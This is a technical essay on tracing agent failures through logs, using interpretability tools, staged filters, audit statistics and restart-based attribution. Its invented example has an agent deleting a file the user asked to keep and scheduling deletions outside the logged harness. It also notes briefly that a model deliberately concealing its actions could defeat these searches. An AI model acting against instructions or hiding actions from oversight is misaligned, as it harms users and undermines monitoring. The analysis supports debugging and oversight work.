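The *closed-system* assumption is that the model's computation determines the outcome. With an agent, the same computation can succeed one day and fail the next because a website has changed.

The second and third are less serious for a single logged call. The log records the whole prompt, including everything the tools returned, so the engineer can edit one line and compare the two versions of call 312 without continuing either episode. The drift between episodes matters only if the engineer wants to know whether the edit would have saved the file in the end. No graph of the model can show whether the deletion did lasting harm, because that depends on whether a backup exists.

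The main difficulty is that the computation behind a given call may not be localized in a few components, and nobody can know in advance whether it is. Aghzal and colleagues consider the objection that researchers could extend existing tools to agents by using them more carefully. They accept that the tools give partial insights, as their own patching and probing did, but argue that these insights do not provide an explanation that somebody could act on. They add that when many components contribute, testing them one at a time quickly becomes unmanageable.

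The reply is stronger than Aghzal and colleagues allow. They didn't build attribution graphs, which trace many features together rather than one component at a time. A contrast that works 38% of the time is also enough for a study, because researchers can keep the pairs that flip and discard the rest, as the tool-call researchers did. Starting from about 1,400 valid actions, that could give over 500 pairs. Any result would apply only to cases where removing an action causes the error, but that would be a start. Aghzal and colleagues also say they don't rule out a better method, and they tested only one model on one type of task.

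### What separates the three cases

The tool-call vector and the steering direction for the web agent are more alike than the studies' conclusions suggest. Both are single directions that change behaviour strongly in the setting where the researchers found them and less strongly elsewhere. Even the tool-call researchers needed components spread across the model to reproduce the decision faithfully. But unlike the web-agent researchers, they had an explanation of what moves the model along the direction.

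| | Tool calls | Memory | Web agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Call a tool or answer in text? | Which of three operations failed? | Why invent this element? |
| Token studied | The marker that opens a call | The first word after a fixed opening | The start of a free-form label |
| Contrast | One verb | One operation's features against another's | A deleted action, which worked 38% of the time |
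| Repeated examples | 300 pairs per model | 200 graphs per operation and size | 300 varied episodes |
| Usable result | A switch for tool calls, with a partial explanation | A diagnosis about as good as reading the log | A format-dependent way to reduce errors |

The successful cases had a known token, a small set of possible answers and hundreds of examples of the same decision. Averaging over those examples removes most of the effects specific to any one prompt. The researchers also selected tractable cases by keeping only verbs that flipped the decision or only runs that the model got right. The web-agent researchers studied whatever failures their agent produced, which is closer to what an engineer faces after a bad run.

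Call 312 falls in between. The target is clear and a one-line edit to the plan gives a good contrast, but the episode contains only one example of the decision. The engineer can create more examples by varying details that shouldn't matter, such as the names of the other files or the order of the directory listing, and then keep the features that recur. Twenty variants would need twenty graphs, but the engineer would mostly read one combined list.

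Tests with edited prompts have already shown that the deletion came from the plan, so the same effort is better spent on call 140. The target there is the first token of the file's name in the plan, and the contrast is between the user's original instruction and a version with "keep" changed to "remove". If the model lists the file with both versions, the instruction isn't affecting the decision, and the engineer can look for the layer where the difference between the two prompts disappears. If a slight rewording of the "keep" instruction leaves the file off the list, the engineer has a pair of prompts with opposite outcomes and a much better chance of finding the features responsible.

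## What a staged search can miss

Every stage of the search keeps a few items and discards the rest, and some of the discarded items will be relevant. Medical statisticians and search-engine researchers have long studied this problem, and engineers can borrow their methods. The search can also miss a failure because no single call caused it, and there is much less evidence on this second problem.

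### How the losses multiply

Let rᵢ be the recall of stage i, measured on the relevant calls that reach it. The recall of a search with k stages is then

R = r₁ · r₂ · … · rₖ

Three stages with 80% recall each keep 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51% of the relevant calls. To keep 90%, three equally good stages would each need about 97% recall.

Search engines often work the same way. A fast method picks candidates from a large collection, and a slower model reorders them. *LUCid* (2026), a paper on finding relevant past sessions with a user, proves that the slower model can't recover what the fast method missed. The slower model returns only items from the list it received, so its output can't contain more relevant items than that list did. *Guiding Retrieval using LLM-based Listwise Rankers* (2025) calls this the "bounded recall problem".

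The formula uses each stage's recall on the relevant calls that reach it, which may differ from its recall on all relevant calls. Suppose an engineer tests a judge and a probe separately on the same 100 relevant calls, and each catches 80. Using one after the other keeps 80 calls if both miss the same 20, but only 60 if no call is missed by both. Multiplying the two rates gives 64, which is right only if the misses are independent.

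### What a longer short list costs

The cost of the search is

C = n₁c₁ + n₂c₂ + … + nₖcₖ

where nᵢ is the number of items that reach stage i, and cᵢ is the cost of examining one of them.

The prices and recall figures are invented. A judge costs $0.05 per call, narrowing a call to a few turns costs $5, and reading one graph costs $150 of a researcher's time. Judging all 400 calls of the invented episode therefore costs $20. In the table, each call on the short list gets two graphs.

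| Calls on the short list | Chance of including the decisive call | Narrowing | Reading graphs | Total with judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | $15 | $900 | $935 |
| 10 | 70% | $50 | $3,000 | $3,070 |
| 30 | 85% | $150 | $9,000 | $9,170 |

Over many such episodes, lengthening the list from 3 calls to 10 costs about $10,700 for each extra decisive call it includes, and lengthening it from 10 to 30 costs about $40,700 for each. That might be worth paying after a serious accident, but not for a deleted settings file.

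The engineer could also send 30 calls to the narrowing stage and still read only six graphs. *Dynamic Trade-Off Prediction in Multi-Stage Retrieval Systems* (2016) points out that the candidate list can be any length, as long as it is no shorter than the final one. Sending 30 calls would cost $1,070, only $135 more than the first row. The narrowing stage would then have to pick three calls out of 30, so its recall would probably fall. The trade is still likely to be good, because the narrowing stage uses the model's activations, while the judge has only the text.

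### Auditing the rejected calls

A team can estimate how many relevant calls a filter misses by examining a random sample of the rejected calls. Suppose the team has 10,000 episodes of 400 calls each, or 4 million calls, and its first filter rejects 3.6 million of them. The team thoroughly examines 300 of the rejected calls and finds nothing relevant.

If a share π of the rejected calls were relevant, the chance of finding none in a sample of n would be (1 − π)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for π gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

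π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives this formula for small medical studies in which no patient has a particular side effect. For a sample of 300, the limit is 0.99%, and the simpler 3/n gives 1%. But with 3.6 million calls, the filter could still have missed up to about 36,000 relevant ones.

The team can infer very little about recall from that limit when relevant calls are rare. Suppose the 400,000 calls that the filter kept include 2,000 relevant ones. If the filter missed 36,000 others, as the limit allows, its recall is 2,000 out of 38,000, or about 5%. To show that recall is at least 67%, the team would need to lower the limit to 1,000 missed calls, which means auditing about 10,800 calls and finding no relevant ones. At ten minutes per call, this would take 1,800 hours, compared with 50 for the first audit.

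Researchers who write systematic reviews have a similar problem, because they may have to screen thousands of papers to find the relevant ones. *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* explains that recall remains uncertain until they have screened every paper, since nobody knows how many relevant ones exist. *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* tested a rule that uses random samples of the remaining papers to decide when screening has reached 95% recall. The rule missed this target in 3.3% of cases, but it saved only 15% of the work on average. *Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening* compared 15 stopping methods on 81 data sets and found only one that reliably reached its target, and that one stopped conservatively. A staged search has to discard nearly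 everything, so it probably can't have a guarantee this strong.

The result of an audit also depends on how well the auditor recognises relevant calls. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding no side effects doesn't show that a treatment has none, because the researchers may not have looked thoroughly enough. If an auditor recognises only half of the relevant calls, the limit doubles to about 2%, or 72,000 calls. An auditor could easily miss call 140, because the plan looks sensible to anyone who doesn't know about the user's instruction.

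### Checking only what the filter flagged

Teams usually examine most of the calls that a filter flags and few of the others. If they calculate recall from only the calls they examined, it will look too high, a problem statisticians call *verification bias*.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients. A scan finds something abnormal in 100 of them. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, which confirms disease in 50. Only 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans have a biopsy, which finds disease in 5. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cases, so its recall seems to be 91%. But only one in ten patients with normal scans had a biopsy, so those 5 cases represent about 50. Scaling up both groups gives 67 cases caught out of 117, a recall of 57%.

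The same bias makes false alarms look more common than they are. Among the patients who had biopsies, the scan correctly cleared only 58% of the healthy ones. Correcting for the bias raises that figure to 91%.

The correction is unreliable when the sample contains few misses. If the 40 biopsies had found two cases instead of five, the corrected recall would be 77%. With one case it would be 87%, and with none it would be 100%. Cronin and Vickers also discuss a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected recall of 100%, which a single missed case would have lowered to 70%. A team auditing a filter should therefore report the number of misses found along with the corrected recall.

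Studies of failure attribution often test judges only on failed episodes, so they don't show how often a judge would find a mistake in a successful one. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, gave four judges 47 failed software repairs and 10 successful ones. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each flagged a mistake in 8 of the 10 successes. Two older models, GPT-5.5 and o3, flagged a mistake in only 4 and 3 of the successes, respectively, but found none in 11 and 13 of the failures.

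Some of the flags on successful runs may have been correct. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Failure as a Process* that 71% of successful coding runs recovered from at least one error. But a correct flag on a successful run doesn't help explain a failure, and it takes up a place on the short list.

### Symptoms that appear late

Zhao and colleagues annotated 1,184 failed runs by coding agents. A language model drafted the labels, and two people checked each one. The median decisive error came at step 7, and the median run became unrecoverable at about step 12. The first visible sign of trouble came at about step 16.

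In one run, the agent tried to move into a project folder at step 2, but the command failed without printing an error message. The agent then built a website in the wrong folder, and the first error message appeared at step 23. A search that kept only the ten steps before this message would keep steps 13 to 22 and discard step 2, so the second stage could not find the cause.

Shen and colleagues located such errors by restarting the agent instead of asking a judge. They define the *prefix value* as

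V(hₜ) = the agent's chance of success if it continues from hₜ

where hₜ is everything that has happened up to step t. To estimate it, they restored the agent's environment as it was after a chosen step and let the agent continue 8 to 32 times. They did this at many points in each of the 47 failed runs, and took the largest drop in V as the decisive step.

This drop came a median of 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came no later than the agent's first edit to the code. Most of the decisive steps (81%) only read something, such as a file, but so did 75% of all steps. A judge would probably struggle to pick out such a step from its text.

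The four judges named 162 steps in these runs, and only 7 of those were where V dropped most. Shen and colleagues also measured V just before and after 95 of the named steps, and in 64 cases it didn't fall at all. These tests used as few as 16 restarts on each side, so they could have missed small drops. The method also identified the exact step only 28% of the time in simulations. Still, V fell by 0.2 or more at only 4 of the 95 steps, so the judges mostly named steps in the wrong part of the run.

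### Two errors, either of which is enough

Suppose the agent in the invented episode makes a second mistake. At call 201 it writes a script that deletes every file with "old" in its name, and it runs the script at call 330.

| Plan at call 140 | Script at call 201 | Settings file |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Deleted at call 312 |
| Corrected | Wrong | Deleted at call 330 |
| Wrong | Corrected | Deleted at call 312 |
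| Corrected | Corrected | Kept |

Correcting either mistake alone doesn't save the file. An engineer who tests one correction at a time would rule out both calls, and the second stage would miss the cause. The final check in Liao and colleagues' method has this weakness because the model assesses one repair at a time.

Letting the agent continue freely after the correction helps only a little. If the agent still writes the same bad script in 90% of the reruns, correcting the plan saves the file in about 2 out of 20, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

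*MAGMA-GEN* (2026), which generates training data from failed robot tasks, allows for several errors in one run. For example, correcting an invalid argument can make a tool call work and reveal that the agent chose the wrong tool. The method can therefore apply several corrections to the same run and check each version by running it.

An engineer could also test corrections in pairs. A short list of ten calls has 45 pairs, while the whole episode has 79,800, so this is practical only for the short list. The test works only if both calls that need correcting are on that list. If each independently has a 70% chance of being listed, both are listed 49% of the time.

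Features inside a call can cause the same problem in the fifth stage. If two groups of features can each produce the file's name, ablating only one leaves the output unchanged, and the engineer may reject a correct explanation. Ablating both together would avoid this mistake.

### Many small pushes towards failure

A failure can also build up gradually. Suppose an agent relies on a slightly inaccurate summary in 100 of its calls, and each use adds 0.05 to the log-odds of failure, which for a probability p are

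log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A 5% chance of failure has log-odds of −2.94. If 100 calls each add 0.05, the log-odds rise by 5 to 2.06, an 89% chance of failure. Correcting any one of the calls lowers that chance by only half a percentage point, and an engineer would need about 60,000 reruns of each version to detect so small a difference reliably. Correcting half of the calls, however, would lower the chance of failure to 39%.

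The second stage misses this kind of cause because no call scores high enough to make the short list. Even if one did, its circuit would show only a slight effect.

Shen and colleagues found some evidence that real failures can be gradual. They call a failure a *cliff* if its largest drop in V makes up at least half of the total of all drops, and *erosion* otherwise. By this definition, 30 of the 47 failures were erosion, as were 40 of 60 with a smaller model. But a failure whose largest drop makes up 45% of the total also counts as erosion. Across the 47 failures, the median share of the largest drop was 39%, so a typical failure probably has a few moderate drops rather than many small ones.

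These results also cover only part of the failures. The agent attempted each task eight times, and Shen and colleagues studied only tasks it solved two to six times. Those tasks account for 84 of about 380 failed runs. On tasks the agent never solved, its chance of success was close to zero from the start, so there was no drop to find.

### Steps that never happened

The agent in the invented example could have avoided deleting the file by checking the user's instructions first. It never made that check, so the log has no span for it, and a judge that ranks the logged calls can't include it.

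An engineer can blame the missing check on an existing call, but the choice of call is partly arbitrary. A check at any of the 171 calls between the plan and the deletion would have saved the file, so they all pass the counterfactual test. Under the rule of choosing the earliest, the blame falls on call 141, where nothing in particular went wrong.

Omissions are easier to find with a list of what the agent should have done. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the first part of a run and judge whether the agent had already passed the point where it could recover. The model caught 3% of the failures in which the agent had ignored a stated requirement when it was given only the task's name, and 22% when it was also given the core requirements. For failures caused by the environment, which tend to be visible in the agent's behaviour, adding the requirements raised the rate only from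 38% to 42%.

A list of requirements helps a lot, but this monitor still missed almost four in five of the requirements that the agent ignored. An automatic check for each required action may work better when the requirement is simple, such as "run the tests before finishing". Liao and colleagues include some such checks. Neither the list nor the checks help with a requirement that the user never wrote down.

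### Actions outside the log

Suppose at call 90 the agent schedules a job to delete old files at 2 a.m. The operating system runs the job later, outside the agent's harness, so the deletion has no span. The settings file appears in a directory listing at call 250 but not at call 251, and nothing logged between them explains the difference.

The logging stage misses this deletion, so the later stages have nothing to examine. Call 90 has a span, but its command may refer only to files older than a certain date, in which case a search for the settings file's name wouldn't find the call.

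One remedy is to record the state of the agent's environment after every step. Shen and colleagues did this to check their restarts, using the list of changed files and the result of each command. In the invented case, such a record would show that the file disappeared between calls 250 and 251, so the engineer would at least know to look for a cause outside the log. But the record wouldn't identify the scheduled job. It also covers only the agent's own machine, so it wouldn't include a change the job made on another server.

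Rerunning the logged commands and looking for differences is less reliable. Shen and colleagues could reproduce only 70 of 94 runs exactly, because the others printed values that normally vary between runs, so a mismatch is only weak evidence of an unlogged action. No published study appears to have measured how often unlogged actions cause agents to fail. A model that deliberately conceals its actions could defeat any of these stages, so a search may find a much larger share of ordinary mistakes than of concealed ones.

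### Patterns across several agents

Suppose five agents share a travel budget of $1,000, but none has a record of what the others have spent. Each books something for $250, a reasonable price, and the total is $1,250. Cancelling any one booking would bring the total back within budget, so all five agents pass the counterfactual test. The rule then attributes the failure to the agent that booked first. With six agents the total is $1,500, and no single cancellation is enough, so no agent passes the test.

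The second stage misses this failure if it examines calls one at a time, because every booking looks fine on its own. Circuit analysis wouldn't help either, because no agent's prompt contains the total, so no single call represents the overspending.

The closest published example involves a single plan rather than several agents. *PIVOT* (2026) presents a method for repairing agents' plans and tests it on travel planning. It finds that repairing one step can leave every step justified but the total cost over budget, so the method checks the whole plan at the end. An engineer could similarly add up the spending across all the agents' logs. This takes almost no computing, but somebody has to think of the check first, and the logs need a shared ID showing which agents worked on the same task.

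A method that looks for specific patterns will probably miss others. Liao and colleagues' method identified the responsible agent less accurately on some longer logs, and they suggest that it may miss kinds of failure that its structure doesn't represent.

### Running different filters side by side

Random audits measure a filter's losses but recover very few of the missed calls. An audit of 300 out of 3.6 million has only a 1 in 12,000 chance of including any particular one. A team can recover more by running two filters on all the calls and keeping everything that either one flags. If their misses are independent, the combined recall is

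R = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)

Two filters that each catch 80% of the relevant calls would then keep 96% of them, compared with 64% if one ran after the other. But if each filter flags 10% of all calls, the two together can flag up to 20%, which would give the next stage twice as many calls to check as a single filter would.

The improvement disappears if both filters miss the same calls. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* describes a similar rule in medicine, where a patient counts as positive if either of two tests is positive. It warns that results from two scans of the same patient are likely to be highly correlated.

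Language-model judges can be just as similar. In the study by Shen and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer on 52 of 57 runs, so using both would add very little. GPT-5.5 and o3 agreed on only 21. Disagreement alone doesn't make a pair useful, since two judges can be wrong in different places. A judge that reads the text and a probe that reads the activations may be a better pair, but their combined recall on agents' calls is unknown.

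Liao and colleagues tested their two searches separately and together:

| Candidates from | Right step named, Magentic-One | Right step named, short logs |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading errors only | 31.0% | 33.3% |
| Loops only | 1.7% | 13.5% |
| Both | 32.8% | 50.0% |

Adding the search for loops gained only one correct answer on the 58 Magentic-One logs, but 21 on the 126 short logs. Some of that gain may come from having up to four candidates instead of two. A fairer test would allow four candidates in every version.

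### Tracing text back to the call that wrote it

An engineer can also use a circuit to return to calls that an earlier stage rejected, as when the graph for call 312 leads back to the plan from call 140. The short list then no longer limits recall, because the engineer is searching the whole log again. This is probably the best remedy for symptoms that appear late.

The number of graphs an engineer has to read depends on how many sources they follow at each step. Following one source through four earlier calls takes four graphs. Following three sources at every step takes 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 graphs, or 120 to 240 hours of reading. But if the engineer follows only one source and chooses the right one 80% of the time, the chance of choosing correctly four times in a row is only 41%.

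The call that wrote a piece of text is easy to find if the harness copied the text exactly, but harder to find if another model summarised it. The harness could solve this by labelling each part of a prompt with the ID of the span that produced it, which adds little to the log's size. For a summary, the engineer would also have to trace the summarising call. If the cause is an omission, there may be no text to trace.

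### Comparing many episodes

Engineers can find some causes only by comparing runs. FAMAS, a method from Chen and colleagues, reruns a failed task many times and compares the runs statistically. It flags steps that appear more often in failed runs than in successful ones as possible causes. Liao and colleagues note that methods like this need a lot of computing, and that FAMAS also requires the correct answer to the task.

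Comparing reruns can separate two errors when either alone is enough to cause the failure. Some reruns of the hypothetical episode will contain only the bad plan, some only the bad script, and some neither. If the file survives only in reruns with neither error, the engineer has found both causes.

Gradual failures are much easier to trace if the engineer can group similar steps. Detecting a single step that adds 0.05 to the log-odds of failure takes about 50,000 episodes, even if half contain the step and half fail. But an engineer who suspects the inaccurate summary can count how often the agent used it in each episode. In 20 episodes with 100 uses each and 20 with none, they would expect about 18 failures in the first group and one in the second.

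Such a comparison can mislead if harder tasks make the agent both use the summary more often and fail more often. To check, the engineer can rerun the same tasks with the original text in place of the summary.

Restarting an episode from many points avoids some of this confusion because all continuations from a given point share the same history. Shen and colleagues needed an average of 331 restarts per failed run. If each restart of the invented episode took 200 calls, 331 restarts would take about 66,000 calls. A simpler schedule cut their restarts to 147, but in simulations it found the exact step only 16% of the time, compared with 28% for the full schedule.

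The measurements can be useful even when they don't identify the exact step. Shen and colleagues used them to decide when to restart a failing run. In 240 real restarts, the agent succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% if it had continued. They calculated that restarting where the judges saw a mistake would have slightly lowered the success rate, partly because some judges would also have restarted runs that were going to succeed.
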